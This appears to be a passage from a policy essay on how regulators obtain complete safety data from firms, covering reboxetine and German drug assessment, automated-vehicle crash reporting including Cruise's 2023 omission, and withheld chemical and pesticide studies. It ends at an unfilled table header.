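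Removing names also works better for reports of staff errors than for data on product safety. Pilots at every airline can learn from an account of a confusing landing approach without knowing who flew it, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a chemical or a drug has to know which product a harmful result concerns.

Incomplete reporting also does less damage in aviation than in product approval. One good account of a hazard can justify a change even if nine other crews did not report it, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a product needs all the studies. A company that leaves out unfavourable studies usually does so deliberately, and aviation schemes do not protect deliberate acts.

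Employees who know their company is withholding a study are in a position more like the pilot's, because they mainly fear for their jobs. The ASRS would be a better model for reaching them than ASAP, because people can report to NASA without their employer's consent, whereas the employer has to sign an ASAP agreement and can leave it at any time.

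## Reboxetine: a drug assessor that refused to judge on partial data

In June 2009, Germany's drug assessment institute reported that it could find no proof that the antidepressant reboxetine worked, because the manufacturer, Pfizer, would not say which trials of the drug existed. Pfizer then handed over most of the missing data, and the full results were much less favourable than the published ones. Since 2011, German law has penalised firms that submit incomplete evidence on most new drugs.

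### The conditions for using a firm's data

The Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) assesses drugs for the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which decides what Germany's statutory health insurers pay for. IQWiG does not license drugs. Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser (2010) note in *Finding studies on reboxetine* that Germany and Britain had allowed the drug since 1997, while the United States rejected it in 2001.

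The G-BA asked IQWiG to assess reboxetine and two other antidepressants, mirtazapine and bupropion XL. IQWiG searched the medical literature, but firms do not publish all their trials, so it also asked the manufacturers. Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues (2010), in *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression*, give the terms a firm had to accept before IQWiG would use its unpublished data:

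1. The firm lists every trial of the drug that it has sponsored, published or not.
2. It supplies full documents, usually the clinical study report, for every relevant trial that IQWiG selects.
3. It allows IQWiG to publish all the relevant data.

The aim was to stop firms from choosing which results IQWiG saw. A firm could refuse to sign, but it could not submit three good trials and withhold the rest. The right to publish also let outsiders check the work, and IQWiG later put the reboxetine study reports on its website.

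### Pfizer's refusal and the preliminary report

GlaxoSmithKline, which made bupropion XL, supplied everything. Pfizer refused repeated requests for a complete list and gave IQWiG no reason, according to IQWiG's *Pfizer conceals study data* (2009). Pfizer told a German newspaper that it had provided "sufficient data", according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer concealing reboxetine data, says IQWiG* (2009). IQWiG had reached a basic agreement on sharing such data with the drug companies' trade body, the VFA, in 2005, but companies had kept refusing requests.

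IQWiG therefore had to find out for itself which trials existed. Trial registers and regulators' websites showed none, but review articles mentioned unpublished trials. IQWiG counted at least 16 trials with about 4,600 patients, and had usable data on only 1,600 of those patients. Three trials had published results for only some of their patients, and six had no full publication. IQWiG warned in its preliminary report, quoted in Discover's *more on suppressed clinical trials*, that there might be other trials.

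IQWiG abandoned its analysis of reboxetine and reported that its benefit was not proven, a weaker claim than saying the drug did not work. It suspected that Essex Pharma, the maker of mirtazapine, had also held back trials, but it published a result for mirtazapine with a caveat.

After the preliminary report came out, both firms released their data. IQWiG's *information on studies of reboxetine* (2009) contains Pfizer's list of at least 24 trials, not all of which met IQWiG's criteria. The final assessment in November covered 17 trials and about 5,100 patients. One trial, which compared reboxetine with the drug venlafaxine, was still not available in full.

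IQWiG's *Antidepressants* (2009) concluded that there was still no proof of benefit from reboxetine, and that there was now proof of harm because more patients stopped taking it because of side effects. The complete data on mirtazapine showed that it did help patients, so IQWiG removed the caveat. Essex had therefore withheld data on a drug that worked, which shows that a firm that withholds data is not always hiding a bad product.

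### How the missing trials changed the result

Eyding and colleagues analysed the 13 trials in acute depression that compared reboxetine with a placebo or with SSRIs, the most commonly prescribed antidepressants. Data on 3,033 of the 4,098 patients (74%) were unpublished.

The size of the effect is easiest to see for remission, which most trials defined as a score of 10 or less on a standard depression scale. In the one published trial in the placebo comparison, 60 patients on reboxetine went into remission and 66 did not, so the odds were 60/66, or 0.91. On placebo, 34 did and 94 did not, so the odds were 0.36. Dividing 0.91 by 0.36 gives an odds ratio of about 2.5, where a ratio of 1 would mean the drug made no difference.

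| Trials against placebo | Remission on reboxetine | Remission on placebo | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published (1) | 60 of 126 (48%) | 34 of 128 (27%) | 2.51 |
| Unpublished (6) | 395 of 938 (42%) | 379 of 930 (41%) | 1.06 |
| All (7) | 455 of 1,064 (43%) | 413 of 1,058 (39%) | 1.17 |

To combine the trials, Eyding and colleagues took a weighted average of the logarithms of their odds ratios, giving more weight to trials with more precise results. The published trial had an odds ratio of 2.51 and a weight of 13.2%. The natural logarithm of 2.51 is 0.92, so this trial contributed 0.132 × 0.92, or 0.12. The six unpublished trials together contributed 0.04. The sum is 0.16, so the combined odds ratio was e^0.16, or 1.17. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 1.51, so the data were compatible with no effect.

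For remission, the odds ratio was 2.51 in the published data and 1.17 in the full data, an overstatement of 115%. The odds ratio for response, meaning that a patient's score fell by at least half, was overstated by 99%. The remission rate was 21 percentage points higher with reboxetine than with placebo in the published data, but 4 points higher in the full data.

In the published trials, reboxetine also looked about as good as SSRIs, with an odds ratio for remission of 0.98. With all the trials included, the ratio was 0.80, so reboxetine was worse. The published data overstated its benefit relative to SSRIs by 23% for remission and 19% for response.

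The published trials understated harm as well. About 10% of patients in those trials dropped out because of side effects, whether they took reboxetine or placebo. In the full data, 12% dropped out for this reason on reboxetine and 6% on placebo. The published trials also suggested that more patients had side effects of any kind on reboxetine than on placebo, but they were too small to establish this. The full data established it, with 84% of patients affected on reboxetine and 72% on placebo.

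The same numbers show why IQWiG insisted on having every trial. In trial 015, one of the six unpublished trials, 43% of patients on reboxetine and 36% on placebo went into remission. If Pfizer had volunteered only that trial, adding its patients to the published trial would have given an odds ratio of 1.85. That is closer to the truth than 2.51 but still far too high, and the larger number of patients would have made it look more reliable. Two earlier reviews, each co-written by an employee of the drug's sponsor, had already included trial 015 but no other unpublished trial, although the others had finished by then.

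Doctors' guidelines relied on the published data too. Britain's clinical guideline on depression described reboxetine as better than placebo and as effective as other antidepressants.

### Disagreement over the complete data

British and European regulators reviewed reboxetine again because of these findings and came to a different conclusion. *Reboxetine* (2011), an article in the British regulator's drug safety bulletin, criticises Eyding and colleagues for excluding a trial of inpatients from their pooled response rate. In that trial, 20 of 27 patients responded to reboxetine and 5 of 25 to placebo. Eyding and colleagues considered the trial an outlier and too small to support general conclusions.

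When the regulators added this trial and other early studies from the original licence application, the odds ratio for response against placebo rose to 1.47 (confidence interval 1.10 to 1.97). They thought the drug worked better in inpatients and in severe depression, and kept it on the market. The article does not address the finding that reboxetine did worse than SSRIs, which matters a great deal to an insurer. In Germany in 2008, a daily dose of reboxetine cost at least €1.87, compared with €0.52 for an SSRI.

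IQWiG's refusal to judge on partial data therefore got the trial results released but did not settle whether the drug worked. Both sides could then see the results when they argued about which trials should count.

### Why the refusal worked

Pfizer risked losing German sales, because the G-BA uses IQWiG's reports to decide what insurers pay for. Those sales were small for a company of its size. Germans took 6.7 million daily doses of reboxetine in 2008, worth roughly €13 million at the prices of the time. IQWiG itself credited public pressure. Its press release accusing Pfizer of concealing data may have mattered more than the sales, especially because the refusal went against Pfizer's own published policy, as CBS News' *Pfizer Violated Own Rules to Hide Depression Drug Studies* pointed out. We can't tell from one case how much each motive mattered.

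IQWiG also knew, partly by luck, that trials were missing, because the review articles mentioned them. Otherwise, it would have had a few published trials that suggested a benefit, no obvious reason to reject them, and no basis for adverse inference, which means treating missing data as bad news.

A compulsory register of trials makes this depend less on luck, if firms must register each trial before they know its result. Eyding and colleagues cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. Firms had not published 31% of them. According to the published literature, 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's analysis put the figure at 51%. The researchers could make this comparison only because the FDA had a list of the trials. European pesticide law now also requires firms to give notice of their studies in advance.

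A register is little help with trials that ended before it opened, and the reboxetine trials had all finished by 2003. IQWiG therefore called for a European law that would make firms publish old trials as well as register new ones. It had also found that existing registers often lacked the data it needed. A 2007 American law already required firms to post trial protocols and results on a public website.

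### The German dossier rule

In December 2010, Germany passed a law that made disclosure to the G-BA compulsory for most new drugs. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Neuordnung des Arzneimittelmarktes in der gesetzlichen Krankenversicherung* (2010), known as AMNOG, requires a firm to submit a dossier, including every clinical trial it has run or commissioned, by the day it launches the drug. The G-BA then decides whether the drug has an added benefit over a comparator, usually an established treatment. If the firm's evidence is late or incomplete even after a request from the G-BA, the added benefit counts as unproven. Insurers then generally pay no more for a year's treatment than they would for the comparator.

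The *Arzneimittel-Nutzenbewertungsverordnung* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2010), the regulation that sets out the details, requires a firm to submit the reports and protocols of all the trials it has sponsored, along with any available information on trials that are still running or were abandoned. The firm has to prove the added benefit, and the G-BA has no duty to look for evidence itself. However, the G-BA and IQWiG can check for omissions by inspecting the file that the firm gave the licensing authority.

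IQWiG's voluntary terms had bound only the firms that signed them, but the Act applied similar demands to every firm it covered and penalized those that refused. It also kept the principle of publication, and the G-BA's current rules require firms to put all information on study methods and results in the parts of the dossier meant for publication (G-BA, 2025). When the European Union was preparing joint assessments of new drugs, the G-BA's impartial members argued that firms should not be able to keep such information confidential in those assessments either (G-BA, 2025).

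The G-BA still lacks data on some drugs. By the end of 2019, it had assessed 265 drugs in 439 procedures and found an added benefit in 57% of the procedures, according to the health insurer DAK. *AMNOG-Report 2018* (2018), a yearly review of how the law is working, found that negative verdicts usually resulted from a lack of study data and not from an analysis of data. Often the necessary data did not exist because the trial used to license the drug had not compared it with the treatment the G-BA had chosen, so the lack of data does not mean that firms were hiding trials. A duty to hand over trials cannot fix that, but the Act lets the G-BA demand further studies and stop insurers paying for a drug if the studies do not arrive.

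Some firms left out data they had. G-BA's *Mündliche Anhörung gemäß 5. Kapitel, § 19 Abs. 2 Verfahrensordnung* (2014) is the transcript of a hearing on cobicistat, which boosts the effect of certain HIV drugs. Its maker, Gilead, had left the section on medical benefit blank. Gilead said it had usable data on only 5% of the patients concerned and had launched the drug at the same price as the comparator, ritonavir. Because it was not seeking a higher price, it lost nothing from a finding of no added benefit.

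The committee's chair, Hecken, objected that even weak studies might have shown whether cobicistat was worse than ritonavir in some respects. He added that there had been several such cases and that the law might need another remedy when whole sections of a dossier were missing. Gilead said its two comparative trials had found the drugs equivalent, so there is no sign that it was hiding harm. But the rule treats a drug with missing data as no better than the comparator, even though it might be worse. A firm with an inferior drug can therefore still gain by leaving its dossier incomplete.

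The Act also made it harder to stop insurers paying for a drug altogether, because the G-BA now had to prove that the drug was inappropriate. The G-BA had opposed this requirement while the bill was before parliament (G-BA, 2010). So an incomplete dossier can lower a drug's price, but it does not by itself take the drug away from patients.

### The cost of marking down a good drug

That limit protects patients if a good drug gets a poor verdict because of missing paperwork, since doctors can still prescribe it and the firm bears the loss first. Patients lose out if the firm rejects the lower price and withdraws the drug or never launches it. DAK found that withdrawals had not become common by the end of 2019, despite earlier fears. DAK's *AMNOG-Report 2024* (2024) describes individual cases of late or missing launches after Germany tightened its price rules for drugs with little or no added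 benefit. Those rules apply whether or not the dossier is complete, so the cases are weak evidence about the harm of punishing missing data.

The procedure also gives firms chances to correct honest mistakes. If a firm submits its dossier three weeks early, the G-BA's office checks it for completeness and usually tells the firm within two weeks what is missing. Gilead did not use this check. A firm can also apply for a new assessment after a year if it has new scientific evidence.

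How much a wrong verdict harms patients depends on what else they can take. Most people with depression could have switched from reboxetine to a cheaper SSRI. Losing reboxetine would have mattered more to patients whom SSRIs did not help, for whom British guidance reserved drugs like it, and perhaps to severely ill inpatients. If IQWiG had also dismissed mirtazapine while Essex was withholding data, patients taking it could have lost a drug that worked.

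When a drug treats a rare disease, for which there may be no other treatment, German law accepts the licence itself as proof of an added benefit, and the firm does not have to submit evidence comparing the drug with other treatments. Under the original Act, this exemption ended once the drug's yearly sales to the statutory insurers passed €50 million. The exemption makes patients less likely to lose a useful drug over a gap in its dossier, but they and their doctors may not learn how well the drug compares with the alternatives.

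## Automated vehicles: from voluntary safety reports to compulsory crash reports

In 2000 Firestone recalled millions of tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers, after treads peeled off at speed and vehicles rolled over. Ford had already begun replacing such tyres in Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, but the law did not require it to tell NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, about a replacement campaign abroad. Congress passed the TREAD Act that October, and it became law on 1 November. The act requires manufacturers to report foreign recalls and to send NHTSA regular early-warning data, including claims of death or injury and counts of complaints and warranty claims.

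Early-warning data can show that a model or a part is causing problems, but Congress did not design them to show whether software was driving. For automated vehicles, NHTSA at first relied on what developers chose to publish. In 2021 it ordered them to report crashes. In 2023 the developer Cruise left the most serious part of a crash out of two of these compulsory reports.

### Assessments that developers wrote themselves

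In September 2016 the Obama administration invited developers of self-driving cars to describe how they handled 15 safety topics. A year later the Trump administration cut the list to 12 and called each developer's response a voluntary safety self-assessment. The topics included the conditions in which a car could drive itself, how it detected other road users, how the developer tested it and what it did after a crash. Developers could answer in general terms, without test results or crash figures, and NHTSA did not approve the answers.

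Leon (2018) reported in *Few Automakers Reported On Self-Driving Car Safety To White House* that only General Motors, Ford and Waymo had submitted assessments by September 2018, although dozens of other companies were testing the technology. Volkswagen promised one "when the time is appropriate". John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, said the three documents were "much more like slick marketing brochures" than accounts of the tests the cars had passed.

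Simpson was a critic of the industry, but the scheme's design made such documents likely. NHTSA did not take the lack of an assessment as a sign of poor safety, so a firm lost little by not publishing one. Publishing one did not prove much either, because a careless developer could describe its safety process in the same general terms as a careful one.

The House had passed a bill that would have made safety evaluations compulsory, and the Senate was considering another. Neither became law.

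### A testing database without safety data

In June 2020 NHTSA launched AV TEST, a public website where companies and states could voluntarily list automated vehicle test locations. It attracted far more firms than the self-assessments had. It began with nine companies and eight states and grew to 38 participants from outside state government and 19 states, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA rejects call to make AV test reporting mandatory*.

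The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, a truckers' trade body, asked NHTSA to make the scheme compulsory and to add safety data. NHTSA refused both, saying they were outside the project's scope. It wanted a database of "high-level information" and did not intend to use it to judge whether the vehicles were safe, although it had promised "other safety-related information" in its launch announcement.

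AV TEST therefore narrowed the participation gap but did not give NHTSA the data it would need to find a defect. Firms had little reason to stay out, since they could take part without disclosing unfavorable safety information.

### The order to report crashes

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) made crash reports compulsory that June. The order is based on a section of the vehicle safety law that lets the agency order anyone to file reports or answer specific questions. NHTSA had held this power throughout the years of voluntary reporting, so it didn't need a new law or regulation.

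The order binds the companies it names once NHTSA has served it on them. In May 2026 it named 106, including carmakers, parts suppliers, software developers and fleet operators. They must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The 30-second window stops companies from leaving out crashes in which the software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

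Reporting duties depend on how much of the driving the system does. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human must pay attention throughout. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current deadlines.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
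|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage, likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |
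| Less damage, if another vehicle struck the automated vehicle | No report | No report |

The reporting deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it has not verified the facts, so it cannot delay a report by prolonging its own inquiry. A company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for a late, incomplete or untruthful report, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would take nearly 14 years to reach the cap, so the cap matters mainly to a company that withholds many reports.

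NHTSA has amended the order three times. The original version required companies to report serious crashes within a day, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). The first amendment, in August 2021, only moved filing to a new website. The second, in May 2023, introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and redefined when a system counts as engaged (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023).

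The third amendment, in force since June 2025, reduced companies' work by ending the one-day deadline, most duplicate reports and the reporting of many minor crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on reports, down from 31,319.

Under the amendment, companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have no crashes to declare. Under the old rule, a company that wanted to hide a crash had to send NHTSA a false statement that month. Now it can send nothing, which is still a violation but looks the same as a month without crashes.

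The order expires three years after the April 2025 amendment unless NHTSA extends it. It also needs periodic approval from the Office of Management and Budget, because nobody has to answer a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid approval number. The last approval ran for three years from March 2023, and in May 2026 NHTSA was asking to have it reinstated.

### What the crash reports show and where they fall short

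NHTSA has received thousands of reports of individual crashes under the order. Neither voluntary scheme required firms to disclose these crashes. The agency now expects about 5,400 reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,700 on driver assistance. It says the driver-assistance reports have informed many investigations, and in 2026 it refused a request to stop collecting them.

But the reports cannot show which system is safest, because they do not include how far each fleet has driven. If one robotaxi company has 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another has 10 in 1 million, the first reports four times as many crashes, but the second crashes five times as often per mile. The nuclear regulator had the same problem with counts of equipment failures. When commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage, it replied that the order was an early-warning system, not a scorecard, and that it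 could ask for mileage in an investigation.

Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect. Driverless cars usually have many sensors and send data to their operators, while some makers of driver-assistance systems may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. If two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes, and one learns of 95 and the other of 40, the first looks more than twice as dangerous. Carmakers raised the same problem with early-warning data in 2003. Under the order, the duty to report applies however a company learns of a crash, but companies do not have to collect data from their cars.

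The public sees less than NHTSA does. A company can ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without these, an outsider may know that a car hit a cyclist but not what the software did. State transport departments, Consumer Reports and an insurers' research institute were among those who raised concerns about confidentiality or about checking the published reports. NHTSA replied that it could not legally share confidential details with third parties, even state governments.

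It also declined to require independent verification, because that would delay the reports and add to their cost. Instead, it compares the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. This check should work better for a fatal crash than for one that only the company's cameras recorded.

The order does not require reports of near misses or other dangerous behaviour without an impact, such as a car blocking an ambulance. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of the vehicles interfering with emergency crews, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

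### What Cruise showed after the San Francisco crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit the pedestrian, and then stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

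The fullest account is an investigation that Cruise and General Motors commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reproduced in Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but did not interview the regulators.

A Cruise engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., and more than 100 employees knew before the company briefed officials later that day. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed its car for the first collision. The company planned to show regulators a 45-second video from the car's nine cameras and answer their questions, without pointing out the dragging. It sent different people to different meetings, and some of them had not seen the whole video.

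| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them first | When they got or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip that stopped just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian | Cruise never showed it to them |
| NHTSA | A video that failed before the dragging, on 3 October | That afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | Most Cruise staff recalled playing the full video over a poor connection on 3 October; officials recalled one that ended when the car first stopped | 13 October at the latest |
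| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video, without technical problems | 3 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides | A phone call on 3 October that did not mention the dragging | 19 October |

The city officials noticed that the car had moved again. They had the video replayed as many as six times, and one asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Cruise's staff confirmed that it was. This suggests that the video could have informed the other agencies too, if it had played properly and they had watched to the end. But with a bad internet connection, those agencies had to rely on Cruise's staff to describe what they had missed, and the staff did not.

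NHTSA's order required a written account of "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote Cruise's first draft. A company lawyer edited the wording, but nobody pointed out that the report omitted the dragging. Cruise filed it at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video. The compulsory report contained less information than the video, which NHTSA had requested by email.

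A second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news of the crash or the pedestrian. One replied that there was none, referring only to the pedestrian's medical condition, and the paralegal filed a report stating that nothing had changed. No lawyer appears to have read it. Cruise did not mention that the car had pulled her forward until its third report, on 3 November, after General Motors had pressed it to include this. By then California had suspended Cruise's permits.

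### How the omission came out and what it cost

NHTSA discovered the dragging when its staff watched the video. On 16 October it opened an investigation into four incidents involving Cruise cars and pedestrians. Cruise had reported two of them, while the other two had appeared only on social media.

The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 10 October it asked Cruise for the footage from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed the DMV a longer video from six cameras, which left out the low front views that showed the movement most clearly. Officials objected that this was not what they had seen before, and Cruise uploaded the full version that day.

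On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars might respond dangerously to pedestrians and that Cruise's omission had hindered the department's work. Cruise had not thought it needed to send the DMV a written account of the crash, because it understood that duty to cover cars on a testing permit and this car was on a deployment permit. The department could still punish the omission because it controlled the permits.

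The fines were small compared with Cruise's other losses. NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to pay $1.5 million. Fortune (2024) reported that the utilities commission could also fine it $1.5 million and that Cruise had offered $75,000. By then Cruise had removed much of its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff. It had also recalled all 950 of its automated driving systems to change how they responded to a collision. The safety failure would have harmed Cruise even if it had reported everything immediately, so the omission accounts for only part of these losses.

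Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence an investigation. The company admitted the offence in November 2024 and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years and can revive it if Cruise breaks the agreement. They could treat an omission as a false record because the order had required the missing details. If Cruise had written the same account voluntarily, prosecutors would first have had to show that the company had a duty to include the dragging.

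The admission does not fit easily with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The law firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. But it also heard second-hand accounts that, after the DMV meeting, a Cruise employee expressed relief that officials had not noticed the dragging. Whatever the motive, a company can leave a gap in a compulsory report by assigning the report to someone who does not have the facts.

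Cruise had also reported other crashes incompletely. When it reviewed its earlier reports to NHTSA, it amended four to add details about the role or performance of its software. NHTSA could find the dragging because it had a video and the crash was already in the news, but less prominent omissions had gone uncorrected until Cruise looked for them. Compulsory reporting left a selection gap here, as it did when chemical and pesticide firms withheld studies they were legally required to submit.

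### From crash reports to rules

A decade after the first call for self-assessments, the United States still has no national standard for how well an automated vehicle must drive. The voluntary schemes gave NHTSA little evidence for setting one. The crash reports have mainly led to investigations of particular companies, as NHTSA intended. Regulators can use them to identify situations in which a system failed, but cannot calculate how often it fails without mileage data.

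Many of the changes NHTSA proposed in 2026 did not depend on crash data. They would adapt old standards to cars without steering wheels or pedals, for example by allowing a car to brake without a foot pedal (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). On the same day in June, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for another voluntary programme, AV STEP, under which it would have evaluated automated vehicles and published more information about them.

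Work on driving performance is at an earlier stage. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rulemaking that would begin by asking the public how to test automated vehicles and track their safety. NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million consortium in which experts and companies will gather data for the first performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Much of the evidence may therefore again come from the companies that must meet the standards. NHTSA could reduce the risk of selective data by requiring participants to disclose their mileage and every relevant crash.

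NHTSA also plans to turn the crash-reporting order into a regulation, which would make the reporting requirement more durable because the order has to be renewed. The agency has said it will reconsider details such as the 30-second threshold.

NHTSA is also gaining influence over individual companies. In July 2026 it let Zoox, a robotaxi developer, put up to 2,500 vehicles a year on the road for two years without meeting parts of eight vehicle standards. Under the conditions of this exemption, NHTSA issues operating authorisations that it can expand as the technology matures. If NHTSA made expansion depend on complete data, Zoox would have a commercial reason to disclose bad results, much as a drug company does when it applies for a licence.

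That month the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress to require companies to run formal safety management systems and to set up national data-sharing. He also asked for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. Depending on how Congress wrote it, the programme could weaken states' power to suspend a company's permit. California used that power against Cruise three weeks after the crash, long before any federal fine.

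## Chemical and pesticide studies withheld despite a legal duty

Chemical and pesticide companies have for years withheld studies that the law required them to submit to regulators. In the United States, 123 companies had settled with the EPA by 1996 under a programme for handing over old studies they should already have reported. In the European Union, two researchers checked 35 studies of how pesticides affect the developing brain and found that companies had omitted nine of them from their latest applications for approval.

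### The duty to report substantial risks

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The company is exempt if it knows that the agency already has the information. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* traces this duty to concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose evidence of dangers, such as that vinyl chloride caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

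The duty took effect in January 1977. It does not require anyone to run tests, so it falls mainly on companies that choose to run them. The EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* estimates that 35 companies will submit 552 reports a year, and explains that larger companies submit nearly all of them because they can afford toxicity studies.

Each company decides whether a finding is reportable. The EPA's *Appendices to OPPT Overview* (2008) tells companies to weigh how serious an effect is against how likely it is. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure a company needs before it must report. Cancer or birth defects in test animals are enough on their own, even if the chemical is still in development. Preliminary results can also be reportable, and companies have 30 days to report them.

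Under the EPA's interpretation, a company that finds more tumours in rats fed a new solvent than in other rats must report the result, even if older studies found no tumours and the company believes nobody will be exposed to the solvent.

Some companies had been using arguments like these to withhold serious findings, according to the EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). Companies replied that the EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, which the agency denied. They also said its very high penalties discouraged them from searching their files for old studies, because each one they reported could lead to a fine.

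### The Compliance Audit Program

The EPA responded in February 1991 with a one-time offer. A company that signed up by May would search its files and submit every study it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. The agency warned that it intended to actively pursue violations by companies that did not join.

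A company reached the $1 million penalty limit with 167 animal studies. A company that submitted 500 paid nothing for the other 333, so its average penalty was $2,000 per study. The limit therefore gave the companies with the most unreported studies no financial reason to stop submitting them partway through.

A senior company official had to certify that the company's final report was true, accurate and complete. If the EPA later found a reportable study that the company had left out, the ordinary penalties applied. This gave companies a reason to submit doubtful cases, but they also had to accept that each study they submitted was a violation, which would count against them if they broke the same rule again.

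The searches took longer than planned. In April, EPA (1991) moved the deadline from October to 28 February 1992. It urged companies to send studies as they found them, and said it would look unfavourably on requests for more time from any company that had sent nothing by the end of November.

The 123 settlements suggest that many companies had broken the law during its first 14 years. We cannot calculate a compliance rate from them, because nobody knows how many reportable studies the industry held or what was in the files of companies that did not join the audit. The EPA's published total of 25,222 reports between January 1977 and December 2025 combines the audit's studies with ordinary reports, so it does not show how many the audit produced.

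Some of the violations may have resulted from honest disagreements about what the law required. While running the programme, the EPA concluded that its guidance needed refining and issued a new version in 2003.

Other capped settlements brought in missing reports. The EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* describes a case in which Hewlett-Packard submitted nine substantial-risk reports. Each would have led to a million-dollar enforcement action without the settlement's cap on liability. The case also helped prompt a joint effort with the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body, in which companies disclosed more than 10,000 violations of a different section of the Act.

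An offer of this kind works best if companies do not expect another one, because companies that do can withhold a new study now and hand it over later for a small penalty.

### DuPont and PFOA

The audit did not bring in all the unreported information. In December 2005, DuPont settled charges that it had failed to report information about human health, environmental contamination and animal toxicity related to PFOA, a chemical it used to make some Teflon products. According to EPA (2005), DuPont had obtained some of this information as early as 1981, ten years before the audit, and some as late as 2004.

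DuPont agreed to pay a civil penalty of $10.25 million, the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained under any environmental law. It also promised $6.25 million for environmental projects, including $5 million to study whether nine of its products could break down into PFOA. Seven of the eight counts were for violating section 8(e). Four of the eight involved information that the EPA obtained only after it had begun its case.

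The company admitted no liability. Its spokesperson said it had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from the EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

By then PFOA had spread far beyond DuPont's plant in West Virginia. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that tests had found the chemical in the blood of 95% of the Americans sampled. The EPA later used information from the settlement in its orders on drinking water near the plant.

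### Comparing American and European pesticide files

European law leaves companies less room for interpretation. A company that wants the EU to approve a pesticide, or renew its approval, submits a dossier of safety studies. One member state reviews the dossier, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) publishes its conclusions, and the European Commission decides with the support of member states. For three decades the rules have required a "full and unbiased report" of the studies conducted, whatever the results. A company has to give an acceptable reason for leaving one out.

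Mie and Rudén (2022) reported in *What you don't know can still hurt you* that a 2001 study of glyphosate-trimesium, a form of the weedkiller glyphosate, was missing from the companies' application to renew glyphosate's approval. The study had found changes in the activity of young rats.

Mie and Rudén then looked for other cases. For *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (2023), they compared the files of American and European regulators for one kind of test, the developmental neurotoxicity study. In this test, a laboratory gives a pesticide to female rats during pregnancy and nursing, then examines the brains and behaviour of their young. The EU does not require the test for every pesticide, but a company that has done such a study must report it.

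The researchers collected studies that companies had sent to the EPA, using four existing collections and a few other sources. They excluded pilot studies and studies of pesticides without an available EU dossier, which left 35. They then checked whether each study was in the latest dossier for its pesticide. Nine of the 35 (26%) were missing, and the researchers found no justification for any of the omissions.

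| Pesticide | Who sponsored the study | Year of study | How EU authorities learned of the omission | Effect on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
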